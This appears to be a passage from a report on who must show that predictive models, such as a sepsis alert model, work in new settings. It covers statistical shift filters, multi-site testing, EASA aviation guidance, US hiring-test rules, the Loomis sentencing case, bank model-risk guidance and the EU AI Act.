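4. It runs a statistical test that starts from the assumption that accuracy has dropped by more than the margin. If the data contradict this strongly enough, the answer is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

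In the last step, the model passes only if there is enough evidence that it works. Too little data gives a result of "inconclusive", so a vendor cannot pass by supplying a small sample.

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with the margin set to zero. The filter never returned "suitable" in the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy on the new data was at least three points lower. It made some mistakes when the drop was smaller. When accuracy on the new data was more than three points higher, it returned "suitable" over 80% of the time.

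The filter also comes with a mathematical guarantee that it will wrongly rate a model "suitable" at most 5% of the time, or at whatever rate the parties choose. The guarantee holds only if they know how far the predictor of correctness is off in both settings and adjust the margin accordingly. Suppose they accept a three-point drop, and the predictor overstates accuracy by one point on the developer's data and by five on the hospital's. The hospital's estimated accuracy then has to be at least one point higher than the developer's for the model to pass. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the developer estimate the error in the new setting by periodically collecting a small labelled sample from a potential user. The guarantee therefore requires some local outcomes, which the method was meant to avoid needing. The margin was not adjusted in the experiments, so their good results are evidence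 about those datasets but were not covered by the guarantee.

The filter deals only with covariate shift. For the model above, it would give the same answer for South as for North, although the model's accuracy at South is six points lower. The filter also compares overall accuracy, which is a poor measure when an outcome is rare. On wards where 2% of patients have sepsis, a model that never gives an alert is 98% accurate. Finally, the filter assumes that both parties provide representative data. Pouget and colleagues consider this reasonable because the user wants a suitable model, but they acknowledge that someone could manipulate the data to get past the filter. They also suggest that the filter could support "auditable service level agreements". The vendor's payment might then depend on the result, which would make the assumption harder to rely on.

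These methods are still worth running because they require few resources and a bad result is a good reason to stop and investigate. Even if the results are good, the model needs a local test.

### What testing at many sites adds

A developer that tests its model at many hospitals can measure how it performs when the setting actually changes. This guards against shortcuts that work in only one place and shows how much performance varies. Platte and colleagues cite WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts between places, devices and periods, where tests in the original setting systematically overstated performance after a shift.

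If the buyer's hospital is like one more random draw from the same pool as the k tested hospitals, each of the k + 1 hospitals is equally likely to have the worst result. The chance that the model does worse at the buyer's hospital than at every tested one is therefore 1 in k + 1.

In the 2026 study of the new Epic model, the lowest AUC among the four health systems was 0.82. On this reasoning, a fifth system has a one in five chance of doing worse. The study covered a great many patients, but the sample size that matters here is the number of health systems, so reducing that chance to one in twenty would require testing 19 of them.

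The weak point is the assumption that a new hospital is drawn at random from the same pool as the hospitals in the validation studies. Hospitals need staff who can run such studies to take part, so a small district hospital probably isn't from that pool. Mukundan and colleagues argue that neither a dataset's size nor its demographic balance can establish that a model will transfer. Someone has to compare the two settings' patients, disease prevalence, how cases entered the data and how staff took measurements.

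A developer can make its tests more informative by choosing sites and conditions that differ in known ways. Platte and colleagues held out first devices, then people, then a later period in their tests in the mines. They found that the input format that did best in random-sample tests did not reliably do best in these harder tests. A developer that tests only on a random sample can therefore choose the wrong version of its model to sell.

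They also trained the same configuration many times to see how much the results varied. One configuration passed easily on its average result, but its results fell into two clusters, and the bottom 5% of runs did far worse than chance. They recommend basing the decision on the 5th percentile instead of the average. This matters for products like the new Epic model, which each hospital retrains on its own data. Each hospital gets one training run, and a good average across other people's runs does not show that its own run is good.

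A randomised trial has a similar limit. It can show that patients did better when staff used the model, which an AUC cannot show. But Mukundan and colleagues point out that the result reflects the combination of model, clinicians and workflow in the trial. If the benefit came from specialists who caught the model's mistakes, a hospital without those specialists may not get it.

### Aviation, where a regulator asks for a bound

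EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for something close to a proof. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02, lists objectives for companies seeking product approval. Under Objective LM-04, the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", and under LM-14, it should then verify them on the test data.

EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between the performance a developer observes during development and the performance it can guarantee in operation. A bound states that the gap is smaller than some ε with probability above 1 − δ. The concept paper gives a classic example, which a developer can calculate from the training data alone:

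gap < √( (d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training cases and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit. If d is one million, which is not large for a neural network, ten million training cases give a bound of about 55 percentage points. Lowering the bound to one point would take more than 120 billion cases.

EASA concluded that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. It drew on its joint 2020 report with Daedalean, a company developing a camera-based landing aid. For now, the concept paper lets applicants use a large separate test set. A bound from a test set does not depend on the model's complexity, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest example.

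This again assumes that test cases and future cases come from the same source, and much of EASA's guidance is meant to make that assumption true. The applicant defines an operational design domain, the conditions in which the model is meant to work. The test data should cover the whole domain and every pair of its parameters, such as fog combined with low light. The applicant should check that the data follow the right distribution and should also test the model on cases outside the domain. EASA won't accept a model that continues to learn in service. An applicant that changes the model after a poor test may need a new test set.

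EASA asks for a description of the setting and evidence from inside it, not proof that a model will work in a setting nobody has described. This suits a landing camera better than a sepsis model, because a picture of a runway shows a runway at every airport. One check EASA suggests is a program that uses only unlabelled data to identify datasets from outside the domain. It could detect unfamiliar weather but not the difference between North and South.

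Defining the domain in which a model must work is difficult even in aviation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method for doing so because EASA gives developers no further guidance on it. In its concept paper, EASA also anticipates that applicants will build bought-in or open-source models into their products, and it lists adapting the domain as the first difficulty. The applicant still has to meet the objectives for a model that somebody else trained.

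None of this was binding in the 2024 paper, which describes itself as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA opened its first formal consultation on AI rules in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the group that helped draft the proposal included the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, and comments were due by February 2026.

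A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework in the rules for each part of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that it would follow in 2026, but EASA's public list, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, did not include it at the end of May. EASA has also consulted on Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds more kinds of AI and higher levels of automation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) still described that issue as a proposal at a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards domain-specific requirements. Until binding rules are in place, EASA can apply the 2024 objectives through the terms it sets for an individual certification project.

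## How have employment testing, sentencing and banking divided the burden of proof?

Employers, courts and banks relied on scores from outside developers long before hospitals bought sepsis models. In hiring and banking, US agencies decided that whoever uses a score has to justify it, although the user can rely partly on the seller's evidence. In sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required only a written warning.

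### Hiring tests and the Uniform Guidelines

The rule for employers grew out of civil rights law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer could not use a general intelligence test that shut out more Black applicants than white ones unless the test was related to job performance. Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Court rejected a paper mill's evidence for its tests. The mill had studied experienced white workers, mostly in senior jobs, but gave the tests to new applicants, who were younger, largely inexperienced and in many cases not white. A statistician would call this difference between the workers studied and the applicants tested a distribution shift.

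The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), adopted by four federal agencies, turned these principles into detailed rules. One of the agencies was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. Under the Guidelines, an employer has to validate a test only if it has an "adverse impact", which usually means that one race, sex or ethnic group is selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, so the employer must validate the test, change it or find another legal justification. If it hires 45 of the women, their rate is 90% of the men's, and the employer normally has nothing to prove even if the test predicts performance no better than chance, because the duty exists to prevent discrimination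 and accuracy matters only as a defence.

The evidence also has to fit how the employer uses the scores. A study that justifies a pass mark may not be enough to justify ranking the applicants.

In the most common kind of validity study, an employer checks whether people with higher scores do the job better. Many employers have too few staff for that, so section 7, *Use of other validity studies*, lets them rely on a study by another employer or by the test's publisher. For studies of this kind, the main conditions are:

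- The study meets the Guidelines' technical standards and clearly shows that the test is valid.
- Workers in the two jobs do substantially the same major tasks, according to an analysis of both jobs.
- The study checked that the test is fair to each group that makes up a significant part of the borrowing employer's labour market. There is an exception where no such check exists and the employer can't feasibly do one.

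Under the last paragraph of *Use of other validity studies*, an employer can't rely on an outside study if something about that study is likely to have affected validity significantly. The employer must then run its own study or deal with the adverse impact in some other way.

Test publishers have a professional obligation to supply evidence, but the employer remains responsible for complying. Section 7, which dates from 1978, therefore advises employers to make sure, before they buy a test, that the necessary evidence exists and that the publisher will hand it over. This advice is close to a contractual evidence requirement.

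Section 8, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), encourages employers to run joint studies. If a joint study meets the technical standards, each participating employer needs its own evidence only where its situation differs in a way likely to affect validity.

Under Section 9, *No assumption of validity*, an employer can't replace evidence of validity with the reputation of a test or its publisher, the test's name, promotional literature, testimonials, the seller's credentials or figures on how many others use the test. By that standard, the adoption of Epic's first sepsis model by hundreds of hospitals would not have counted as evidence that it worked.

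All of this puts the duty on the employer, although in *Mobley v. Workday* a job applicant is suing the vendor of the screening software.

### The Guidelines in late 2026

The federal government is now dismantling these rules. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines were still in effect but unlawful. Its main objection is that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race, but it also objects to the burden of proof. It counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for the most common kind of study and says a typical employer cannot understand them. In its view, aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose.

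Other agencies have acted since:

- The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, in *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), removed the Labor Department's copy of the Guidelines from 26 October 2026.
- OPM, the federal government's personnel office, deleted references to them from its hiring rules but kept the requirement that federal selection methods be job-related and based on a sound analysis of the job.
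- The EEOC plans to rescind its own copy. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives the projected dates as November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for its taking effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review.

On that timetable, the EEOC's version still stands in December 2026 but has only weeks left.

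However, the employer's duty comes from a statute and will outlast the Guidelines. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, once a worker proves that a practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, so workers can still sue. According to the National Law Review, employers are losing the accepted method of proving their defence. Courts may still use the old principles.

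The complaint about complexity is partly fair, because small employers will produce little evidence under a rule they can't follow. But presuming that a test is job-related works badly for AI screening tools. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), a former EEOC chair warns that these tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. Under the presumption, a rejected applicant would have to show that the tool isn't job-related, with less access to it than the employer or developer has.

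### The professional rule for an untested use

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* cover far more than hiring. They are published by three US professional bodies, which represent education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists. *History of the Standards* lists the 2014 edition as the latest. The Standards aren't law, but courts often cite them.

Test developers have to state how they intend people to interpret the scores and which populations the test is for. If nobody has investigated a likely use, developers have to say so and caution users against that use. Under Standard 1.4, anyone who uses a test score in a way that nobody has validated has to justify that use with a rationale and, if necessary, new evidence.

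The reason is that a test, like a model, is valid only for particular uses. The chapter on *Validity* gives the example of a test of conscientiousness, which a psychologist might use in counselling, an employer in hiring and a researcher in studying the trait itself. Each use calls for different evidence. For this reason, the committee that wrote the first version of the standards, in 1954, considered and rejected a seal of approval for good tests, the kind of seal the radiologist relied on when trusting every certified program on the desktop.

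If the sepsis developer followed these standards, it would have to tell the district hospital that all its evidence came from intensive care, and the hospital would have to justify using the model on general wards. If the developer recommended the model for wards, it would have to give the hospital evidence from wards. The division of the duty therefore depends heavily on the developer's stated purpose for the product. A vague statement would let the developer sell to everyone while leaving each buyer unsure whether its own use counted as new.

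### The case for relying on pooled evidence

Until the 1970s, industrial psychologists mostly believed that an employer needed its own validity study because results varied widely between workplaces. A test might predict performance well at one firm and apparently not at all at another with the same jobs. In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued, in *Development of a General Solution to the Problem of Validity Generalization*, that much of this variation was due to chance because the studies were small.

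Psychologists measure a test's validity by the correlation between scores and job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose five employers each give the same test to 68 workers, a typical sample size for such studies at the time, and get correlations of 0.08, 0.17, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42. The first employer concludes that the test is useless, while the fifth concludes that it is excellent. Schmidt and Hunter's method, in its simplest form, has four steps.

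1. Average the results. The mean is 0.25.
2. Calculate the variance of the results, which is the average squared distance from the mean. It is 0.0141.
3. Calculate the variance that chance alone would produce if the true correlation were 0.25 everywhere. The formula is (1 − r²)² / (n − 1), which gives (1 − 0.25²)² / 67 = 0.0131.
4. Subtract. The remainder is 0.0010, and its square root, the estimated standard deviation of the true correlations, is about 0.03.

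Chance accounts for 93% of the variation between the five firms' results, so the test probably works about equally well at all of them. A sixth firm with similar jobs should expect a correlation near 0.25. If that firm ran its own study of 68 workers, the margin of error would be about 0.22. If the true correlation were 0.25, nearly half of such studies would not produce a statistically significant result. A rule that made every employer do a local study would therefore lead many to throw out a test that works.

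Schmidt and Hunter also allowed for other distortions, such as differences in how reliably employers measured performance. Their argument seriously challenges the view that local validation is always the better evidence.

Small studies are also bad at detecting real differences, an objection Osburn, Callender and colleagues raised in 1983. Suppose the true correlations in the example above vary between firms, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so that the test is more than twice as useful at some firms (0.35) as at others (0.15). Five studies of this size would still vary as little as these did, or less, about 45% of the time. The example therefore shows only that chance could explain the variation, not that it does. More studies would help, but only if they include workplaces like the new one.

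Pooled estimates can also share a mistake. An employer can measure the performance only of people it hired. If it hired them for their high scores, their scores are bunched together and the correlation comes out lower than it would among all applicants. Researchers correct for this with a standard formula, in which r is the measured correlation and U is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread among those hired:

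corrected correlation = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

With r = 0.25 and U = 1.5, the corrected figure is 0.36. But many studies test workers the employer had already hired by other means. These workers' scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so U is close to 1 and the correction is small.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, that earlier researchers had often applied large corrections to studies of existing workers. Schmidt and Hunter had put the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51 in a much-cited 1998 summary. The new estimate was 0.31, which moved these tests from near the top of the ranking to below structured interviews, job knowledge tests and some other methods. In 2024, Sackett and other colleagues used only studies from this century and got 0.22. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute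 the 2022 paper's advice against correcting studies of existing workers.

Pooling still reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove errors the studies share, and those errors affect everyone who relies on the pooled figure. If Epic had pooled tests of its first sepsis model from hundreds of hospitals, all with the same flaws as its own test, the result would have been very precise but far too high.

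### Sentencing with a score nobody had tested in Wisconsin

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from an interview and the defendant's criminal record. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this at sentencing. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he couldn't challenge the scores' scientific validity because the developer, Northpointe, treated its weighting of the factors as a trade secret.

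In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Judges could consider the scores as long as they did not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Any pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores also had to contain a written warning. Two of its points concern the setting:

- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population.
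- Northpointe had not developed COMPAS for sentencing. Its purpose was to help corrections departments with decisions on treatment, supervision and parole.

The warning also covered the trade secret, studies that raised questions about racial disparities, and the fact that the scores describe groups, not individuals.

Both the population and the use were new, so under Standard 1.4 the state would have had to justify each before using the scores. The court instead allowed the use and told judges about the gap. It stressed that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change, but it didn't set a deadline for a Wisconsin study or require one as a condition of using the scores.

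A warning is honest and easy to give, but it doesn't help a judge decide how far to discount a score. An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) argued that judges would be unable to weigh the concerns because the warning gave no idea of how serious they were. A nurse can act on the finding that 14% of the sepsis model's alerts on general wards are right, but not on a warning that the model "has not been tested on general wards".

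The trade secret was also less of an obstacle to validation than the case makes it seem. A researcher can check whether high-risk defendants in Wisconsin reoffend more often using their scores and later records, both of which the state could obtain. New York had already done such a study of its own probationers in 2012. Loomis could not have done one himself. He needed the weights to contest his own score, which is a separate problem from testing whether the scores work in Wisconsin.

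### What bank supervisors asked about vendors' models

Banks buy models to estimate which borrowers will default, to value assets and to spot money laundering. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, on the risks of using models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017.

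The bank supervisors' guidance on vendors is probably the clearest early attempt to divide the duty between developer and deployer. It told banks to require developmental evidence from the vendor explaining the product's components, design and intended use. Vendors were also to supply test results, state the model's limitations and say where its use might be problematic. After the sale, they were to keep monitoring performance and disclose the results to their clients.

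But banks still had to validate their own use of the product. The supervisors accepted that a bank might not see the code and would then have to rely more on other methods. For example, if a bank in a farming region buys a credit model that the vendor built on loans to city shops, the bank has several ways to validate it without the code.

- It can change one input at a time, for instance by raising an applicant's debts, and see whether the predicted risk moves sensibly. This is sensitivity analysis.
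- It can run the model alongside a simpler one on the same applicants and look into the cases where they disagree. This is benchmarking.
- It can score its own past loans. If the model gives a group of farmers a 3% risk of default and 6% of them defaulted, its probabilities are wrong for that group.

Supervisors also expected the bank to find out what data the vendor had used and judge how well the data represented the bank's own customers. They expected it to have a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model or went out of business.

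The supervisors addressed this guidance to banks, so a vendor's share of the work depended on what its customers could negotiate. A large bank could tell a vendor that its supervisor expected the evidence, but a district hospital generally can't say the same.

### What replaced SR 11-7 in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main principle for vendors' models. Even if a bank does not receive the code, data or method, the principles of model risk management still apply, and either the bank or an outside party should validate the product. Sound practice includes understanding the data the vendor used to develop the model and comparing its outputs with what happened. A bank that extends a model beyond its original application should consider further analysis of the new use.

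The agencies have since weakened this expectation considerably. Their current guidance describes "sound practice", whereas SR 11-7 stated what banks should require. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists "streamlined expectations" for validating vendors' models among the changes. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, but they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

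They also left out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must choose suitable controls under their general risk management. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including these kinds. In July, the consultancy CRA (2026) still described that request as planned.

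The guidance therefore still covers a conventional model for predicting loan defaults but not a language model that reads loan applications, even though the buyer probably knows less about how the language model was built and how it behaves.

### What the three fields share, and where a modern model differs

In all three fields, a good result elsewhere does not settle whether a score works for a new population or purpose. Employers and banks could use the seller's evidence but were still responsible for how they used the score, and secrecy about the formula did not excuse them. The Wisconsin court required the least, but even it thought a judge had to know if no local study had been done.

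The consequences of lacking evidence differ across the three fields. An employer that can't prove its test is job-related can lose a discrimination case. Until 2026, a bank without evidence for its model could face criticism from its supervisor. A Wisconsin court that used COMPAS without a local study only had to include a paragraph about the lack of one. The same formal requirement can therefore lead to very different amounts of testing.

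The old arrangements are harder to copy for modern AI models, partly because a vendor can change a model overnight. A printed aptitude test stays the same until its publisher issues a new edition, so a ten-year-old study is at least a study of the same test.

The Guidelines also assume that people can tell which differences matter. A job analyst can compare two clerical jobs and see that the main tasks are the same. But two hospitals can look alike in every respect anyone thought to compare and still differ in something that affects a model's performance, such as their monitors. Checking for similarity is worthwhile, but it gives less assurance when the developer doesn't know what the model's predictions depend on. General-purpose models make this harder, because their developers can't study every use in advance and almost every buyer has a use that nobody has validated.

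The third difference is the amount of data, which partly favours local testing. Schmidt and Hunter worked with studies of 68 workers. The 2026 study of Epic's new sepsis model was so large that chance can explain very little of the gap between the AUCs at Michigan and MetroHealth. Large deployers can therefore measure real differences that employers in the 1970s could not.

Small hospitals are still in the position employers were in, with too few cases to test a model well on their own. If a district hospital has 50 sepsis cases to test on and the model catches 40 of them, the measured sensitivity is 80%, with a margin of about 11 points either way. That is precise enough to reveal a very poor model but not to choose between two decent ones, which is one reason for current proposals to pool tests of AI models across buyers. Such a hospital would do best to combine results from similar hospitals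 with a local check for large failures, as section 8 of the Guidelines allowed employers to do with joint studies.

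## Who must show validity under the EU AI Act?

The US hiring rules and bank guidance placed duties on whoever used a score. The EU AI Act also places duties directly on the developer, which it calls the provider if the developer puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system has to show that it is accurate enough for the purpose the provider has stated. The deployer has to keep to that purpose and monitor the system. The Act doesn't expressly require either of them to test the system on the deployer's own cases before use.

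A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring borrowers. Annex I lists EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. AI that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if the law requires an outside assessment of the product. A sepsis model sold as a medical device would usually be high-risk for that reason.

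These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) postponed them in July 2026 by amending the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply to Annex III uses, such as hiring tools, from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The delays are 16 months and 12 months, respectively.

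### What the provider has to show

The provider's duties depend on the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the Act's definition of this as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A brochure that promotes a sepsis model for "every ward in the hospital" can therefore widen the range of settings in which the provider has to show that the model works.

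*Article 10*, which the European Commission publishes online with the 2026 amendments marked, requires data for training, validation and testing to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Under Article 10(4), the data must also "take into account, to the extent required by the intended purpose", the features of the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. A vendor that sells its sepsis model only for intensive care can rely on intensive-care records, but if it sells the same model for all inpatients, it will struggle to defend a dataset with no ward patients.

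Article 10 requires the provider to consider distribution shift before the sale, but the provider chooses how finely to describe the setting. It could describe the setting as "adult inpatients in European hospitals", which covers thousands of sites, including a district hospital with old monitors. Article 10 does not require data from each site.

The provider also has an easier way to show compliance with Article 10(4). Under Article 42(1), the law presumes that a system complies if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting where it is meant to be used (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 42*). The presumption covers the data but not accuracy, so a sepsis model built on records from the right wards could benefit from it even if its inputs included antibiotics given because doctors already suspected sepsis.

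Accuracy comes under *Article 15*, which requires an "appropriate" level throughout the system's life and obliges the provider to declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. *Article 13* lists what else the instructions must contain. For a buyer in a new setting, the most useful items are:

- the intended purpose
- the accuracy the provider found in testing and the accuracy a deployer can expect
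- any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy
- when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people, and relevant information about the training and test data.

Neither article names a metric. A provider that declared an AUC of 0.83 and nothing about calibration or false alarms would still have stated a level and a metric. The item on foreseeable circumstances requires more. The share of alerts that are correct foreseeably drops where sepsis is rare, so a provider that sells to both intensive care and general wards should have to tell buyers about the drop, even if it hasn't measured it on their wards.

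Before the sale, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements. The provider carries out the assessment itself for hiring tools. An independent body assesses medical devices that need an outside assessment. In both cases, the deployer gets the instructions for use, but the provider does not have to show it the full technical documentation.

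After a system is sold, *Article 72* requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The data "may be provided by deployers", but the article doesn't oblige a hospital to send its patients' outcomes. Without those outcomes, the vendor of a sepsis model can't tell how many of its alerts are right.

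### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must use and monitor the system according to the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months where it controls them. If the deployer has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

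Article 26(4) comes closest to requiring local validation. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the system's intended purpose. A hospital would presumably have to check that its monitors and laboratory supply the kinds of readings the model needs, and that it isn't using an adult model on children.

That check doesn't involve outcomes, so it couldn't distinguish between North and South, the two imaginary hospitals with identical records. If the records fit the intended purpose at one hospital, they fit it at the other, and both would comply. South would learn that most of its alerts were false only through monitoring, and only if someone recorded which flagged patients had sepsis. The logs would help because they can preserve the alerts for later comparison with diagnoses.

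The 2026 amendments made one kind of local test easier by giving deployers a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this legal basis. A hospital can now use it, under strict safeguards, to check whether a model misses more sepsis cases in one ethnic group than another. The provision doesn't require the hospital to run this check.

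### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on all the provider's duties through its own actions. Under *Article 25*, paragraph 1, this happens if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the parties can allocate the duties differently by contract
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
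- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Article 3(23) of the 2024 Act, as reproduced by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, defines a substantial modification as a change to a system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

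Each hospital in the 2026 study of Epic's new sepsis model had retrained it on local patients. A European hospital that did the same could become the provider of its own version if the vendor had not planned for local retraining. If the vendor had planned for it and assessed the effects, the hospital would probably remain a deployer.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. Schnurr's more ambiguous examples are applying the unchanged tool to all the retailer's job openings, retraining it each year on fresh applications, and lowering the shortlist cut-off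 through the vendor's own settings page.

Schnurr concludes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that covers many wards, cut-offs and retraining methods needs evidence for all of them and remains responsible for them. A narrow assessment requires less evidence, but more customers will become providers themselves when they adapt the product.

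The definition of substantial modification works less well when several systems depend on one another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's model to rate patients' risk before surgery. Another vendor's model monitors patients on the ward afterwards, and the rating affects how readily it raises an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its model, as the conformity assessment allowed, which improves its predictions for elderly patients. The ward model now receives ratings unlike those its vendor tested it on, and it may start to miss patients who are getting worse. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, so nobody has a reason under the definition to reassess the combination.

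### Who can demand evidence from whom

When a deployer becomes a provider, the original vendor stops being the provider of that specific system. Under Article 25(2), it then has to cooperate with the new provider. The 2024 Act already required it to supply necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. The 2026 amendments specify that, where relevant, this includes:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
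- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

That last item is the closest the Act comes to a right to test somebody else's model. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This exception makes sense only for systems that aren't already high-risk, so the vendor of a high-risk sepsis model could hardly use it. But Article 25(5) preserves trade secret protection, which may limit what the vendor has to hand over.

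Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies parts for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models.

Since August 2025, Article 53 has also required makers of general-purpose models to give companies that intend to build systems on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, its size and architecture, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data, but it does not list test results. A company building a hiring tool would therefore learn what the model is for and roughly where its training data came from,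 but not necessarily how well it ranks job applicants.

The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose models, provides for them to give regulators further information, in confidence, on request. One stated reason for a request is to check a high-risk system that another company has built on the model.

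| Organisation's role | What it can demand | From whom | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Instructions for use | Provider | None |
| Deployer that has become a provider | Documentation, known limitations and failure modes, targeted access for testing | Original provider | Original provider clearly ruled out conversion to high-risk |
| Provider using another company's components | A written agreement on the help it needs to comply | Supplier | Free and open-source tools, except general-purpose models |
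| Company building on a general-purpose model | Annex XII documentation | Model maker | Open-source models, except the most powerful |

Only the first row covers an organisation that remains a deployer. Article 25(2) refers to "new providers", Article 25(4) to "the provider of a high-risk AI system" and Article 53 to providers that build on the model. Article 13 requires the instructions to be "complete" and, when appropriate, to describe the test data, so a hospital could reasonably argue that they should state whether the provider tested the model on general wards. But this argument only affects what the instructions must contain, and doesn't give the hospital the underlying test reports or a right to run the model on past patients if the licence forbids that.

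Oddly, a hospital that keeps to the intended purpose has a weaker legal claim to evidence than one that departs from it and becomes a provider. This is because the original vendor remains answerable to the authorities for uses within the intended purpose. But the hospital is still the one acting on the alerts, and if it wants more evidence than the instructions provide, it has to negotiate for it in the contract.

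### A hospital in another country

Suppose a vendor trains a sepsis model on data from Dutch intensive-care units and sells it for adult intensive care throughout the EU. A Portuguese hospital buys the model for its intensive-care unit and follows the instructions.

The vendor remains the provider. Its stated purpose includes Portugal, so its data must take account of any Portuguese characteristics that matter for that purpose. The vendor might argue that septic patients are much the same in both countries. That argument would be more convincing if the vendor had compared the two countries' treatment practices and laboratory methods, or tested the model in several countries. Without Portuguese data, the vendor would also have more difficulty claiming the presumption in Article 42(1).

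As a deployer, the hospital has to check the input data it controls and monitor the model, but it doesn't have to run a silent trial first. Both parties might therefore comply before anyone has measured the model's accuracy on any Portuguese patients. If the model then harms someone, compensation falls under other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive.

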